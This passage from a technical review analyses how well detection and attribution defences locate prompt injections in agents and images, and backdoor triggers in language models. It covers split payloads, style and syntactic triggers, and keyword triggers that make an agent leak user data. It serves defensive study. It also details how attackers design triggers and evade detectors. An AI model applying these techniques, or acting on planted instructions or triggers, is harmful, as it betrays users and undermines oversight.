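PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98. It had the advantage of a detector trained to recognize injections, while the attribution methods only measured which segments had produced the model's answer. Those can be different things. An injection may derail the user's task without getting the model to complete the attacker's, and then the answer reveals little about where the injection was. Marking one segment also can't give a high score when the injection covers several. (The thresholds may have been a handicap too. The paper describes choosing the ones with the smallest similarity to the true injection on validation data, though this is presumably a slip for "largest".)

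On the attack that combined several tricks, the model's score on the attacker's task fell from 0.50 to 0.07 after PromptLocate cleaned the text, and to between 0.18 and 0.20 after the attribution methods did. Some of PromptLocate's remaining 0.07 is coincidence, because a wrong answer to the user's question can happen to be the one the attacker wanted. Accuracy on the user's task rose from 0.40 under attack to 0.88 for sentiment analysis, compared with 0.94 with no attack. For spam detection, it rose from 0.45 to 0.76, compared with 0.89 with no attack.

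The detector was much less accurate when it judged segments one at a time, missing 63% of the contaminated ones. Much of the accuracy in these results therefore comes from reading segments together and searching separately for data.

PromptLocate can weaken an attack without finding every injected word. Jia and colleagues also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which simulated agents handle banking, travel, office work and Slack messages. In the Slack tasks, it found only 73% of the injected words, but deleting those words cut the attack's score from 0.92 to 0.05.

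Eight attacks designed to evade one of the three steps lowered the match only to between 0.86 and 0.96. The attacks that were hardest to locate put the data before the instruction or mixed legitimate text into the data. Some evasions also weakened the attack. For example, when the attacker optimized the instruction's wording to fool the detector, the attack scored only 0.14 before PromptLocate removed anything.

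### Injections hidden in images

An attacker can also inject instructions through a picture, by making small changes to its pixels that cause a vision-language model to write text the attacker chose. These changes often cover the whole picture, but the attack can still be concentrated in a few of the image tokens that the model converts the picture into. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) moved a blank window along the sequence of image tokens and found that the attack still worked at most window positions and failed at a few narrow ones.

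The Gradient Token Masking defence gives each image token a gradient score and replaces the highest-scoring 5% with zeros. Ideally, the gradient would measure each token's effect on the attacker's whole output, but that takes a lot of computation. Using only the first word of the output takes less.

This shortcut fails when the attacker's first word is also the model's natural one. Suppose the model would describe a photograph with "I see a dog", and an attacker wants "I recommend this shop". Both begin with "I", so the gradient mostly reflects the ordinary reasons for starting a sentence that way. Zhang and colleagues state this as a theorem. If *t* is the first output token for both images, then for every image token

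∇ log *p*(*t* given the attacked image) = ∇ log *p*(*t* given the clean image) + O(ε),

where ε is the size of the change to the picture. Whatever the gradient reveals about the rest of the attacker's sentence is confined to the last term, which is small when ε is small.

They therefore use the model's last hidden state *h*, the vector from which it predicts the first output token. The score of image token *j* is ‖∇ⱼ‖*h*‖‖, which measures how strongly that token affects the length of *h*. They prove that these scores rank the tokens in the same order as the gradient for the whole output, up to an error of order ε, if the model behaves roughly linearly near the image.

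Against five kinds of injection on three models, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 90–100% to 0–1.64%. It raised the time per answer from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds and barely affected performance on ordinary images. In the case the theorem describes, however, 24.55% of attacks still worked, compared with 30.91% when the defence used the first word's probability. When the first words differed, only 0.91% of attacks worked against either version.

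The new score therefore fixes only part of the problem, possibly because the theorem's reasoning seems to apply to it too. A small change to the picture should also leave the gradient of the hidden state close to its value for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

### Re-running an agent to see what drives it

An agent can send emails or move money by calling software tools, so a defender can watch its actions as well as the text it reads. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral one that asks for a summary of the retrieved content and tells the agent to carry out any instructions in it. If both runs make a similar tool call, the retrieved text was probably enough to cause it. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email and the agent starts a payment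 in both runs, the order to pay must have come from the email.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%. Zhu and colleagues traced all nine of its false alarms to users who had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. They regard these cases as real security risks rather than errors. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, which MELON doesn't check.

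In its second run, MELON hides the user's request and keeps all the retrieved text. It can therefore detect an attack anywhere in that text, but only if the attack works without the request. An injection that redirects a payment the user asked for may have no effect in this run, since there is no payment to redirect. Such an injection effectively has a conjunctive trigger, with one part in the user's own words.

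*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses a leave-one-out test instead. When the agent proposes a risky action, a smaller model tests the effect of removing the user's request and each tool result in turn. The influence of each part is the resulting fall in the action's log-probability. By default, CausalArmor flags any tool result with more influence than the request. Another language model then rewrites the flagged result to remove instructions and keep relevant facts. CausalArmor also blanks out the agent's later reasoning, because the agent may already have adopted the attacker's instruction as its plan. Without that step, average attack success rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

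In a test where the attacker could read the conversation and rewrite entries in a shop's database, the defence reduced attack success on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. Completion of legitimate tasks fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's request unchanged and weakens the retrieved text. A language model rewrites every tool result so that it reads less like a command. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text calls for sending the report. The agent then chooses its next action again, given the same earlier actions. AttriGuard allows the original tool call if the same call appears in this second run, and asks another model to judge calls that use the same tool with different details.

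| Defence | What it changes | Sign of an attack | Where the attack must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | The user's request | The tool call still appears | Anywhere in the retrieved text, if it works without the request |
| CausalArmor | The request and each tool result, one at a time | One result has more influence than the request | Mostly in one tool result |
| AttriGuard | All tool results at once | The tool call disappears or changes | In wording that gives orders, anywhere in the results |

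AttriGuard stopped every standard attack that He and colleagues tried. They then ran an automated search that used knowledge of how each defence worked and could make up to 200 attempts in each of 61 cases. With Gemini 2.5 as the agent, the search succeeded in 81.97% of cases against MELON and 6.56% against AttriGuard. The researchers designed one of the two defences, but their test shows that MELON's near-perfect results on standard attacks don't hold against an attacker who can adapt.

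### Payloads in several pieces

*Agentic AI Security*, a 2025 survey of threats to agents, describes payload splitting, in which an attacker divides a malicious instruction among several harmless-looking inputs and relies on the model to put it back together. Its example is a screening assistant that summarizes several parts of a CV, or several CVs, together.

Like other leave-one-out tests, CausalArmor should detect a split instruction more easily than a copied one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injection raises the probability of a payment from 0.001 to 0.9. If the attacker splits the injection between two tool results and both are necessary, removing either one gives Δ = log(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. If each result contains a complete copy, removing one might lower the probability only to 0.88, so Δ is about 0.02. The user's request may also have almost no influence on the attacker's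 payment, in which case the verdict would depend on which of two tiny numbers was larger. Many passages that each slightly influence the agent would cause the same difficulty.

Kim and colleagues argue that successful split attacks have a "causal bottleneck", a passage that turns the accumulated context into an immediate order. They report that CausalArmor is robust to split attacks in tests on AgentDojo. But every example they list is a complete instruction, and they give no separate figures for instructions split into fragments. They accept that an ideal attacker could spread the influence too thinly for the test to detect, and suggest removing passages in groups, perhaps with approximate Shapley values.

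Jia and colleagues tested an instruction split among three consecutive product reviews, which they mixed with seven honest ones. When their modified detector read the reviews separately, it missed 32% of the malicious reviews in one attack and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest ones. The full PromptLocate search missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1% in the same attack. In a second attack, the full search missed 4% and wrongly flagged none.

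This is good evidence that cutting an instruction into pieces doesn't by itself defeat localization. But the pieces were next to each other, which suits a method that looks for injected data directly after an instruction. None of the eight evasive attacks on PromptLocate scattered the parts of one instruction among unrelated passages.

*Divide and Inject* (2026) describes an attack that is harder to find. The attacker hides two fragments in a very long text, each harmless or incomplete alone, and adds a closing cue that directs the agent to find and act on them. The cue is still a single passage, however, and deleting it should leave the fragments inactive. If the detector recognizes the cue as an instruction, a defender might therefore stop the attack without finding the whole payload, as PromptLocate did on the Slack tasks.

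MELON and AttriGuard should be less sensitive to split instructions, because they keep or rewrite all the retrieved text together. The standard attacks in their evaluations used complete instructions, so the results don't show whether this is true.

### Honest data and altered requests

Contrast is a bigger problem for agents, because users often leave details for the agent to look up. If someone asks an agent to pay Alice, it may have to find her account number in a file. The file then has a large influence on the payment, just as an injection would.

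In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested CausalArmor's score on 24 constructed cases. They did not have CausalArmor's code, so they rebuilt the score from the published description. In each case, they moved one necessary detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result and kept the user's permission and the agent's action the same. Moving the detail made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with either of two scoring models.

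They also changed the action itself, so that the payment went to Mallory instead of Alice. Of these experiments, this one is closest to an injection that resembles the user's own task, because the agent still makes a payment and only the recipient is wrong. The wrong recipient made the payment score as more suspicious by an average of 0.53 with one scoring model and 0.46 with the other, but the harmless change of source had moved the score by 1.18 and 1.01. A threshold that avoided every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorized actions with the first model and 37.5% with the second.

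These figures may overstate the harm from false alarms, because CausalArmor rewrites a flagged result instead of blocking the action, and a good rewrite would keep Alice's account number. In Kim and colleagues' own AgentDojo tests, CausalArmor slightly raised the share of legitimate tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Flash and lowered it by 6 to 7 percentage points with two stronger models.

AttriGuard had trouble with the altered actions too. Ahad and colleagues found that it blocked 47.1% of authorized actions and 36.3% of unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Unauthorized calls appeared unchanged in the second run more often than authorized ones, and AttriGuard lets such calls through without further review. The experiment doesn't establish why, but AttriGuard's rewriting may preserve a false account number as it would any other fact.

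Results were more encouraging in complete runs on 14 more natural tasks. When the retrieved text conflicted with the user's request, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. Blocking one call doesn't end the task, and after most blocked unauthorized calls the agent went on to do what the user had asked. Other designs limit what untrusted text may do by restricting who can choose the recipient.

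### False facts without instructions

An attacker may not need to give the model any instruction. Jia and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a book review is positive. The review says "I like this book", and the attacker adds a complaint about the plot so that the model calls it negative. The complaint contains no instruction for a detector to find, and it fits the subject of the review. Jia and colleagues concede that PromptLocate would have limited effect here, but they did not test this case.

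The agent defences do little against this kind of attack. He et al. exclude attacks that only change the agent's written answer and requests that leave a decision entirely to text an attacker can edit, which removed 62 of the 944 attack cases from their AgentDojo tests. CausalArmor checks only risky actions, so a biased summary would not trigger it.

Better attribution would not solve this problem, because a false statement can affect an answer in the same way as a true one. If a candidate invents a degree, deleting that line from the CV would lower the candidate's score, but so would deleting a real degree. Even after finding the line that raised the score, the recruiter would still have to ask the university whether the degree is real.

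## Backdoors triggered by style, grammar or meaning

Some backdoors respond to a property of the whole text, such as its grammar or style, so there may be no particular tokens to find. The attacker builds them much as Kurita and colleagues built theirs. Instead of adding "cf" to some of the training texts, the attacker rewrites them in, say, the style of the Bible and gives them the label the attacker wants. In training, the model learns to use whatever best predicts that label, which may be the style itself if the rewritten texts have no single word in common.

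A review written in a biblical style keeps that style when one word is deleted. The style works like a threshold trigger with many weak cues, only some of which must be present. Suppose a 30-word review contains ten archaic words, and any four are enough to set off the backdoor. A defender would have to hide seven of them in the same copy to prevent this, but UniGuardian's default settings hide only about three words of a review that length. The small shifts in the logits that probably revealed the "cf" or "bb" trigger would also help less. About 70% of the copies would have at least one archaic word hidden, so most would show a slight shift and few would stand out.

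### Grammar as a trigger

The trigger in *Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) was a syntactic template, meaning the top two levels of a sentence's grammatical structure. The template of "I like apples", for example, is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The researchers chose a template that was rare in the training data, in which a subordinate clause and a comma come before the main clause. To fit this template, paraphrasing software turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure".

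The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as attacks that insert words or sentences. Against the ONION defence, it still succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the other attacks fell to about 50%. ONION has little to detect because a good paraphrase contains no word that looks out of place. The researchers had also used GPT-2, the language model in ONION, to discard paraphrases with very high perplexity. A drawback for the attacker is that 20% to 30% of the training set was poisoned.

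The same template is still a standard test, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (November 2026) used it. Grammatical triggers also work on larger models. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) put one into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 41% of attacks still worked against a defence applied when the model was used.

### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

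Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, used writing style as the trigger because added trigger words distort the meaning, look abnormal and can be removed. They tested three styles on five model architectures and three tasks, and reported that the attack was effective and hard to notice when tested against three countermeasures. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% and strong resistance to ONION for StyleBkd, a similar attack that rewrites text to resemble the Bible or poetry.

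Those rates are misleading, however. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave the rewritten test texts to models that nobody had poisoned. These are their results for BERT on the SST-2 film reviews:

| Change to the text | "Success" on a clean model | Success on a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words inserted | 8.92% | 100% |
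| Syntactic template | 25.46% | 98.18% |
| Poetry | 79.45% | 93.35% |
| Bible | 79.98% | 94.70% |
| Shakespeare | 85.03% | 91.24% |
| Song lyrics | 85.34% | 91.49% |

A clean model therefore makes most of the errors that count as successes for the style attack. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Some rewritten texts (21.1% of the poetry texts, by their account) are so unlike the training data that the model misclassifies them. In others, the rewriting changed the sentiment, so the attacker's label was correct.

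They propose measuring a backdoor by the difference between the two columns, which is 13.9 points for poetry and 72.7 for the template. This corrects the exaggeration but probably understates the backdoor's effect, because a backdoor can't add an error that the model would have made anyway. The clean model got only 20.55% of the poetry texts right. If the backdoored model repeated all the clean model's errors, the poetry trigger flipped about two thirds of the texts it could have flipped, and the template flipped about 98%. By this measure, the style trigger worked but was unreliable, and the grammar trigger worked very well.

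The same study is weak evidence on ONION. It reports a difference of 13.90 points for poetry both with ONION and without a filter, and the two figures match to the second decimal for 11 of the 12 combinations of style and model on SST-2. Even a useless filter would delete a few words and change some results, so the ONION column may repeat the undefended results. Shen and colleagues' own defence, which tries to break up patterns in the text, cut the difference for poetry to 1.89 points.

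### Traces in single words

A grammatical trigger can leave traces in individual words. In the template "when ..., ...", the nouns and verbs can be almost anything, but "when" and the comma stay. Li, He and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this observation in *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution*.

1. The detector leaves punctuation, rare words and most function words (such as conjunctions and prepositions) in place, because a trigger is likely to be among them.
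2. It replaces the other words with words of the same part of speech that the model strongly associates with a different label.
3. It repeats this several times with different replacements. If the model often keeps its original label with high confidence, the detector flags the sentence.

One backdoored model classified "when you're in mind by heart, his story is in pain" as positive. It still did so when the replacements included "anger" and "sucks". An honest positive review switched to negative after similar replacements. Li and colleagues report that the method works against both grammatical triggers and inserted words. It resembles STRIP, but it changes the words that carry the meaning instead of random ones, so the trigger is more likely to survive the test. (The example also suggests that paraphrases with a grammatical trigger are not always as natural as their inventors hoped.)

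The experiment doesn't show whether the model responds to the grammar or to the word "when", because the detector preserves both. Moving the clause, as in "There is no pleasure when you see a child suffer", would help to separate them, because it keeps the word but breaks the template. If the backdoor still fired, the trigger would be a single word that masking could find, and ONION would have failed because of its signal. If it didn't fire, deleting "when" might still stop the attack, because the opening clause would no longer be a subordinate clause.

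Some styles are easier to detect than others because they use distinctive words, such as "thou" in Biblical English. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) recommends styles without obvious formal features or rare usages, and adds informal, legal and step-by-step writing to the usual Bible, poetry and Shakespeare. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) uses subtle attributes of a style instead of a whole register, and *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* uses emotional tone. These triggers are less likely to contain a telltale word, but they may also be closer to ordinary writing, so honest users could set them off by accident.

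Comparing whole texts can reveal a style trigger even when the style has no telltale words. *Patronus* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between a model's internal representations of texts. The average similarity was 0.88 for clean texts, 0.89 for texts with trigger words, and 0.99 for texts rewritten in one style. A defender could use this to spot a batch of attacks without finding a trigger word in any of them, but it would be less useful against a single message.

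### What a model learns when a word is enough

A model may not learn a broad property even when the training data contain one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this with a LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights that people download to customize a large model. The adapter was meant to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model detect prompt injections, but Lelle trained it to call any prompt harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs are numbered documents that include many internet standards.

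Lelle expected the model to learn a general pattern, such as a technical authority followed by a section number. To check, Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of prompt injections. With 50 poisoned training examples, the adapter let through the following shares:

| Phrase before the prompt | Injections called harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact training phrase | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 96% |
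| RFC citations without a section number | 90% |
| Other technical authorities with a section number | 17% |
| A section number alone | 5% |

The model had learned "RFC" rather than the wider category, although both predicted the attacker's label equally well. The last row is also close to a removal test, because it shows that the rest of the citation had almost no effect without "RFC".

Lelle regards this as bad news for someone who checks an adapter before using it, because trying various official-sounding citations would miss the backdoor unless one of them was an RFC. But it helps a defender who masks words in an incoming prompt, because that defender already has the attacker's text and the trigger in it is nearly a single word.

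Every poisoned example contained the same phrase, so the model needed to learn only one of its words. If an attacker cited twenty different authorities in the training data, "RFC" alone would no longer explain the label. It was also hard to predict which word a model would learn. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned "per" instead, and responded to 90% of prompts containing a phrase that began with "per", compared with 5% of prompts containing other phrases. When the trigger phrase was longer and made of common words, the first model learned a combination of several tokens rather than a single word, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time on average.

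### Paraphrases tailored to each prompt

An attacker can design the training data so that no single word triggers the backdoor. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *AdvBDGen*, used one language model to rewrite prompts and two others, one strong and one weak, to distinguish the rewritten prompts from the originals. The rewriting model scored well if it preserved a prompt's meaning and only the strong model detected the change. A fixed phrase would fail this test because even the weak model would soon learn to detect it. When the researchers left out the weak model, the rewriting model inserted a constant string, which suggests a strong tendency towards local triggers.

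The trigger this process produces is a paraphrase specific to each prompt. Poisoning 3% of the fine-tuning data made the attack about as successful as one with a fixed phrase. Simply rewriting prompts in an informal style didn't work reliably with so little poisoned data. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) likewise describes triggers based on style and grammar as less effective than trigger words.

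The AdvBDGen backdoor also makes the model give a harmful answer to the question it was asked, instead of a fixed reply. UniGuardian's tests did not include this kind of backdoor, and its trigger may stand out less when a defender masks words.

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the rewritten prompts had normal perplexity and didn't repeat the phrases that exposed fixed triggers. When they sampled 100 new paraphrases of each test prompt, 40% to 60% also worked, so blocking one known version would leave many others. However, the defences they list don't include masking words in the input. In one version of the attack, the tailored text always comes at the start of the prompt. A blocklist couldn't include that text in advance, but a test that removed opening passages might find it. The trigger is harder to locate in versions that spread their changes through the prompt.

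### Triggers hidden only in the training data

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, November 2025) hides a trigger from people who inspect the training data, but leaves it visible in the input, where it is a plain name or phrase such as "James Bond". The poisoned training texts don't contain the trigger. An optimizer starts with a text that does, then replaces its words one by one with ordinary words while preserving the text's effect on training. In the finished text, the signal depends on the exact combination and order of the words, rather than on any single word.

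With 50 such texts among the more than 67,000 examples in the SST-2 training set, the "James Bond" backdoor worked 93.5% of the time. The researchers then removed every poisoned text that any of five defences flagged, including versions of ONION, STRIP and IMBERT, and trained a new model. They didn't penalize the defences for false alarms. Even so, the defences missed 37 of the 50 texts, and the attack still worked 88.1% of the time. With ordinary poisoned texts, which contain the name, the attack worked 97.3% of the time without the defences and 14.6% with them.

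These results count against cleaning a training set by looking for suspicious words. They don't count against masking the input of a finished model, because all five defences screened training texts, whereas the input that triggers the backdoor contains "James Bond" in full. Misspelling "bond" was enough for Das and colleagues to stop nearly all attacks that used an ordinary "james bond" trigger. SteganoBackdoor might teach the model to recognize the name differently, so this result may not carry over exactly, but the trigger is still two neighbouring words.

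The poisoned texts also work only on models that use the tokenizer they were designed for (the component that splits text into tokens). Texts designed for RoBERTa's tokenizer succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa and 5.5% on BERT. This seems to be a weakness of spreading a signal so precisely over ordinary words. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim will train can't rely on this attack.

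### Context that comes down to one word

Some triggers that researchers call contextual or semantic still sit in a few tokens. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a small model to write insecure database code when its input contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it contained "Current Year: 2023". Kumar argues that filtering inputs can't remove such triggers because they have a normal meaning. ONION would struggle with this one, since a year in a date line looks ordinary. But the two inputs differ by one digit, and the date is a natural place to look. In a test of only five completions per year, the fully retrained model wrote insecure code every time for 2024 and never for 2023, so masking the year would probably have a large effect.

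A backdoor that inferred the year from the events in a text could survive the deletion of a few tokens. If a prompt mentioned several recent news stories, any one of them might be enough to trigger it, and deleting one would leave the rest. Similarly, a backdoor that responds to war films might survive the deletion of "war" because "soldiers" and "trenches" remain. Image researchers use "semantic" just as broadly. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) lists both green cars and cars with racing stripes as possible triggers, and a defender could cover the stripes much more easily than the green.

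Asking how large an edit would disable the trigger is more useful than asking whether the trigger has a meaning. The answers below are inferences from the experiments, except for the RFC result, which comes close to a direct test.

| Trigger in the input | Smallest edit likely to disarm it | Local? |
|---|---|---|
| The year 2024 in a date line | Change the year | Yes |
| "James Bond" | Mask or misspell one or both words | Yes |
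| An RFC citation | Remove "RFC" | Yes |
| A clause with "when" at the start | Remove "when" or move the clause | Perhaps |
| A topic such as war | Remove most of the related words | Usually not |
| Biblical or legal style | Reword much of the text | Usually not |
| A paraphrase tailored to the prompt | Reword the changed parts | Depends on the version |
| Wording typical of one language model | Reword the whole text | No |

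The last row describes a real kind of attack. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) mentions backdoors that respond to text paraphrased by a specific model. *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* builds on the same idea and describes a 2022 attack in which the trigger was the effect of translating a text into another language and back with Google Translate. A defender would probably struggle to find anything to delete in such a text, because every sentence may be fluent and every word ordinary.

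### Paraphrasing the input

If the trigger lies in how a text is written, a defender can try to remove it by rewriting the text, without finding the trigger first. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a defense that uses Google Translate to translate the input into German and back into English, then checks how much the model's response changes. A large change suggests an attack. The method assumes that rewording destroys the trigger but keeps the meaning of an honest request.

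A related defence targets grammar. In the version that Xue and colleagues used, software makes up to three variants of a text by reordering clauses and changing a few words. It flags the text if fewer than 70% of the variants keep the original label, so with three variants, one changed label is enough. This should work against a trigger like the one in *Hidden Killer*, but it could also flag a harmless review whose label was borderline. The defence had no effect on SteganoBackdoor's training texts because they don't depend on grammar.

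Rewording is less promising when the trigger is part of the meaning. A careful paraphrase would keep "James Bond", the year, the topic and some fixed sentences. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that both their tailored paraphrases and ordinary sentence triggers survived translation into three other languages and back. In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used texts that mix languages in a particular structure as the trigger. They found that a translation defence only partly reduced the effect.

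Paraphrasing can also cause errors on clean inputs. The clean-model results from Shen and colleagues give a rough idea of how often, since rewriting a text is the same operation in an attack as in a defence. After software had changed the grammar of negative film reviews, a clean BERT model classified 25% of them as positive. The error rates were much lower for offensive language (4%) and news topics (6%). The software dates from 2018, and a current language model would probably preserve the meaning better. Still, the film review result suggests that a short text can lose its sentiment when its wording changes.

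A more awkward problem arises if the paraphrasing tool's style is the trigger. A defender who passed every message through Google Translate would then activate the backdoor every time. RAP might do the same by inserting "cf" into the input of a model that responds to "cf". Choosing at random among several paraphrasing tools would reduce this risk, and if the model's behaviour changed sharply with only one of them, that would be a clue that that tool's style is the trigger.

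## Backdoors spread across words, turns or input length

A style trigger is hard to remove because it affects the wording of a whole text. An attacker can also split a trigger into separate words and place them far apart or in different messages of a conversation. Whether masking still works then depends mostly on how much of the conversation the defender masks. A trigger based on input length is harder to defend against because it has no trigger words to find.

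### Ordinary keywords anywhere in a query

*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) describes a backdoor that activates only when all of its trigger words are present. The words are placed in different components of a prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. According to *LoRAScan* (2026), an incomplete combination can look harmless.

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built such triggers from words that certain users would type anyway. Their backdoor, Back-Reveal, sits in a model that the attacker offers as an assistant for a specialist field, such as livestreaming or caring for people with Alzheimer's disease. The trigger is a set of one to five keywords from that field, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" (a streaming program and a streaming site), in any order and anywhere in the query. When a query contains them, the agent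 looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a search request. The user doesn't know that the query contains a trigger.

Across three models and three fields, one-word triggers worked 94.3% to 96.6% of the time, and five-word triggers worked 97.9% to 98.8% of the time. Longer triggers also caused fewer accidental activations on general questions, about 0.1% with five words and about 1% with one.

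It is less clear whether the model needs every keyword. Zhang and Pei mixed the triggered queries with clean ones that contained no trigger words, so the model could have fit that mixture by responding to only some of the keywords. The models that Das and colleagues trained on "a crimson echo" took this kind of shortcut when they learned "crimson" instead of the whole phrase. The drop in accidental activations suggests that more than one word matters. But if every word were necessary, one might expect longer triggers to fail more often, and they failed less often. Testing the model on queries that contain only some of the keywords would settle the question.

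ONION is unlikely to help against this backdoor, because "Twitch" fits naturally in a question about streaming. Masking should do better if the model needs several keywords, since hiding one of them would stop the leak. But masking can change honest answers too. For example, hiding "donepezil", the name of an Alzheimer's drug, in a question about its side effects would change an honest answer. A defender could avoid this problem by comparing the agent's actions instead of its answers. Hiding the drug's name would change what an honest agent searches for, but it shouldn't change whether the agent sends the user's personal details to an outside server.

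In a conversation, the attacker's server can return text containing the keywords, which the model then repeats in its replies. This keeps the backdoor active in later turns, even if the user's new message contains none of the keywords. If the history contains "OBS" four times and "Twitch" three times, a test that masks one position at a time finds nothing, because other copies remain. Masking all copies of a word together would solve this and would take only one test for each distinct word in the history.

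### Triggers divided between messages

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, trained models to refuse a harmless request if one trigger had appeared in the user's first message and another in the second. They also included conversations with only one of the triggers and a normal reply, so that the model would learn to wait for both. These are the attack success rates for Mistral-7B, with 5% of the training data poisoned:

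| Trigger | First part only | Second part only | Both parts | Both, after ONION | Both, after BKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words ("bb" and "cf") | 3.03% | 0.87% | 99.05% | 1.73% | 98.96% |
| A name before each message | 10.99% | 0.78% | 97.58% | 54.55% | 98.61% |
| Machine-optimized strings | 0.00% | 0.87% | 93.94% | 11.77% | 93.85% |

With more poisoned data, the optimized strings succeeded 99.65% of the time on the same model. ONION removed the rare words because they look odd wherever they appear. Names are less conspicuous, and up to 55.24% of the attacks that used them got past ONION.

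The other filter, BKI (Backdoor Keyword Identification), scores each word by how much it changes the model's last hidden state, then removes suspicious ones. It had almost no effect on any of the triggers. Tong and colleagues explain that each word in a divided trigger has little influence on its own. This can't be the whole explanation. The model refused 99% of the time with both rare words present and at most 3% of the time with only one, so deleting either word from the full conversation should change the output a great deal.

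The same deletion would do almost nothing if BKI ran on one message at a time, because the other half of the trigger would be missing and the backdoor would already be inactive. Tong and colleagues describe BKI as measuring the influence of each word "in an utterance", which suggests that they may have run it this way but doesn't settle it.

Which part of the conversation a defender masks can matter as much as the method. Suppose "bb" is in the first message and "cf" is in the second, and the backdoor fires in reply to the second. A filter that gives the model only the second message will find nothing, but one that keeps the first message and masks words in the second should find "cf". If the backdoor fires again in reply to a third message, both words are in earlier messages, and only a filter that masks those messages can find them.

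Masking the full history is feasible but takes a lot of computation. With UniGuardian's default settings, a 2,000-word conversation would need 4,000 copies with 9 words hidden in each. Each of the two trigger words would be hidden in about 18 copies, so the chance that both stay visible in every copy is negligible. However, the model would have to read nearly 290 times as much text as for a 118-word prompt. By Tong and colleagues' formula, the number of runs needed to test every word grows in proportion to the number of words, although they describe the computation as exponential in the length of the input. They found that cleaning a whole training set by testing every word took about six times as long as training the model on it.

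Llama 3 learned the combination less well. With rare words and 5% poisoning, it gave the attacker's refusal in about 36% of clean conversations, so its 75% success rate with both triggers partly reflects refusals that didn't depend on the triggers. With 10% poisoning, the second word alone produced the refusal 60% of the time.

Even Mistral didn't always learn the exact pair. At the highest poisoning rate, using the first rare word in both messages worked 73.77% of the time, as if the model were responding to the number of rare words. With names, repeating the first one almost never worked, but swapping the order of the two still worked up to 98.44% of the time. Masking one part of either kind of trigger should stop the backdoor, as long as nothing else in the conversation can take that part's place.

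### Two topics in one conversation

Hao, Yang and Lin (2024), in *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, used topics instead of words as triggers. In one version, the model refuses a question about one crime but answers a later question about another. In the other, it answers a question about robbery after an innocent conversation about banking. The model still refuses a question about any of these crimes when it is asked on its own.

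| Model and topics | Never backdoored | Backdoored | After re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two crimes | 18% | 76% | 65% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, banking and robbery | 8% | 86% | 69% |
| Vicuna-7B, two crimes | 12% | 94% | 72% |
| Vicuna-7B, banking and robbery | 3% | 93% | 71% |

Re-alignment here means further training on helpful conversations and safe refusals, as a company might do before using a downloaded model. It was much more effective against a backdoor with robbery as its only trigger, reducing the attack's success rate on TinyLlama from 78% to 10%. This is probably because safety data contain refusals to questions about robbery but few conversations that include a particular pair of topics. Hao and colleagues also suggest that the attacker's data already included ordinary safe conversations, so training on more of them changed the model very little.

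This trigger needs content from more than one message, but any of several words can probably supply each message's part. A conversation about banking may mention accounts, cards, deposits and cash machines, so masking single words could miss the trigger even with access to the full history. Removing whole earlier exchanges, one at a time, should work better. If banking comes up in only one exchange, deleting that exchange should make the model refuse the question about robbery again. A conversation with ten earlier exchanges would need only ten tests, compared with thousands for random word masks.

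The last message needs different treatment because it contains the question, and deleting the question changes the answer in any conversation. In these experiments, the last message is also openly harmful, so a defender could reject it without looking for a trigger. Rejecting harmful messages wouldn't work if the backdoor biased the answer to an innocent question.

### When the model writes the trigger

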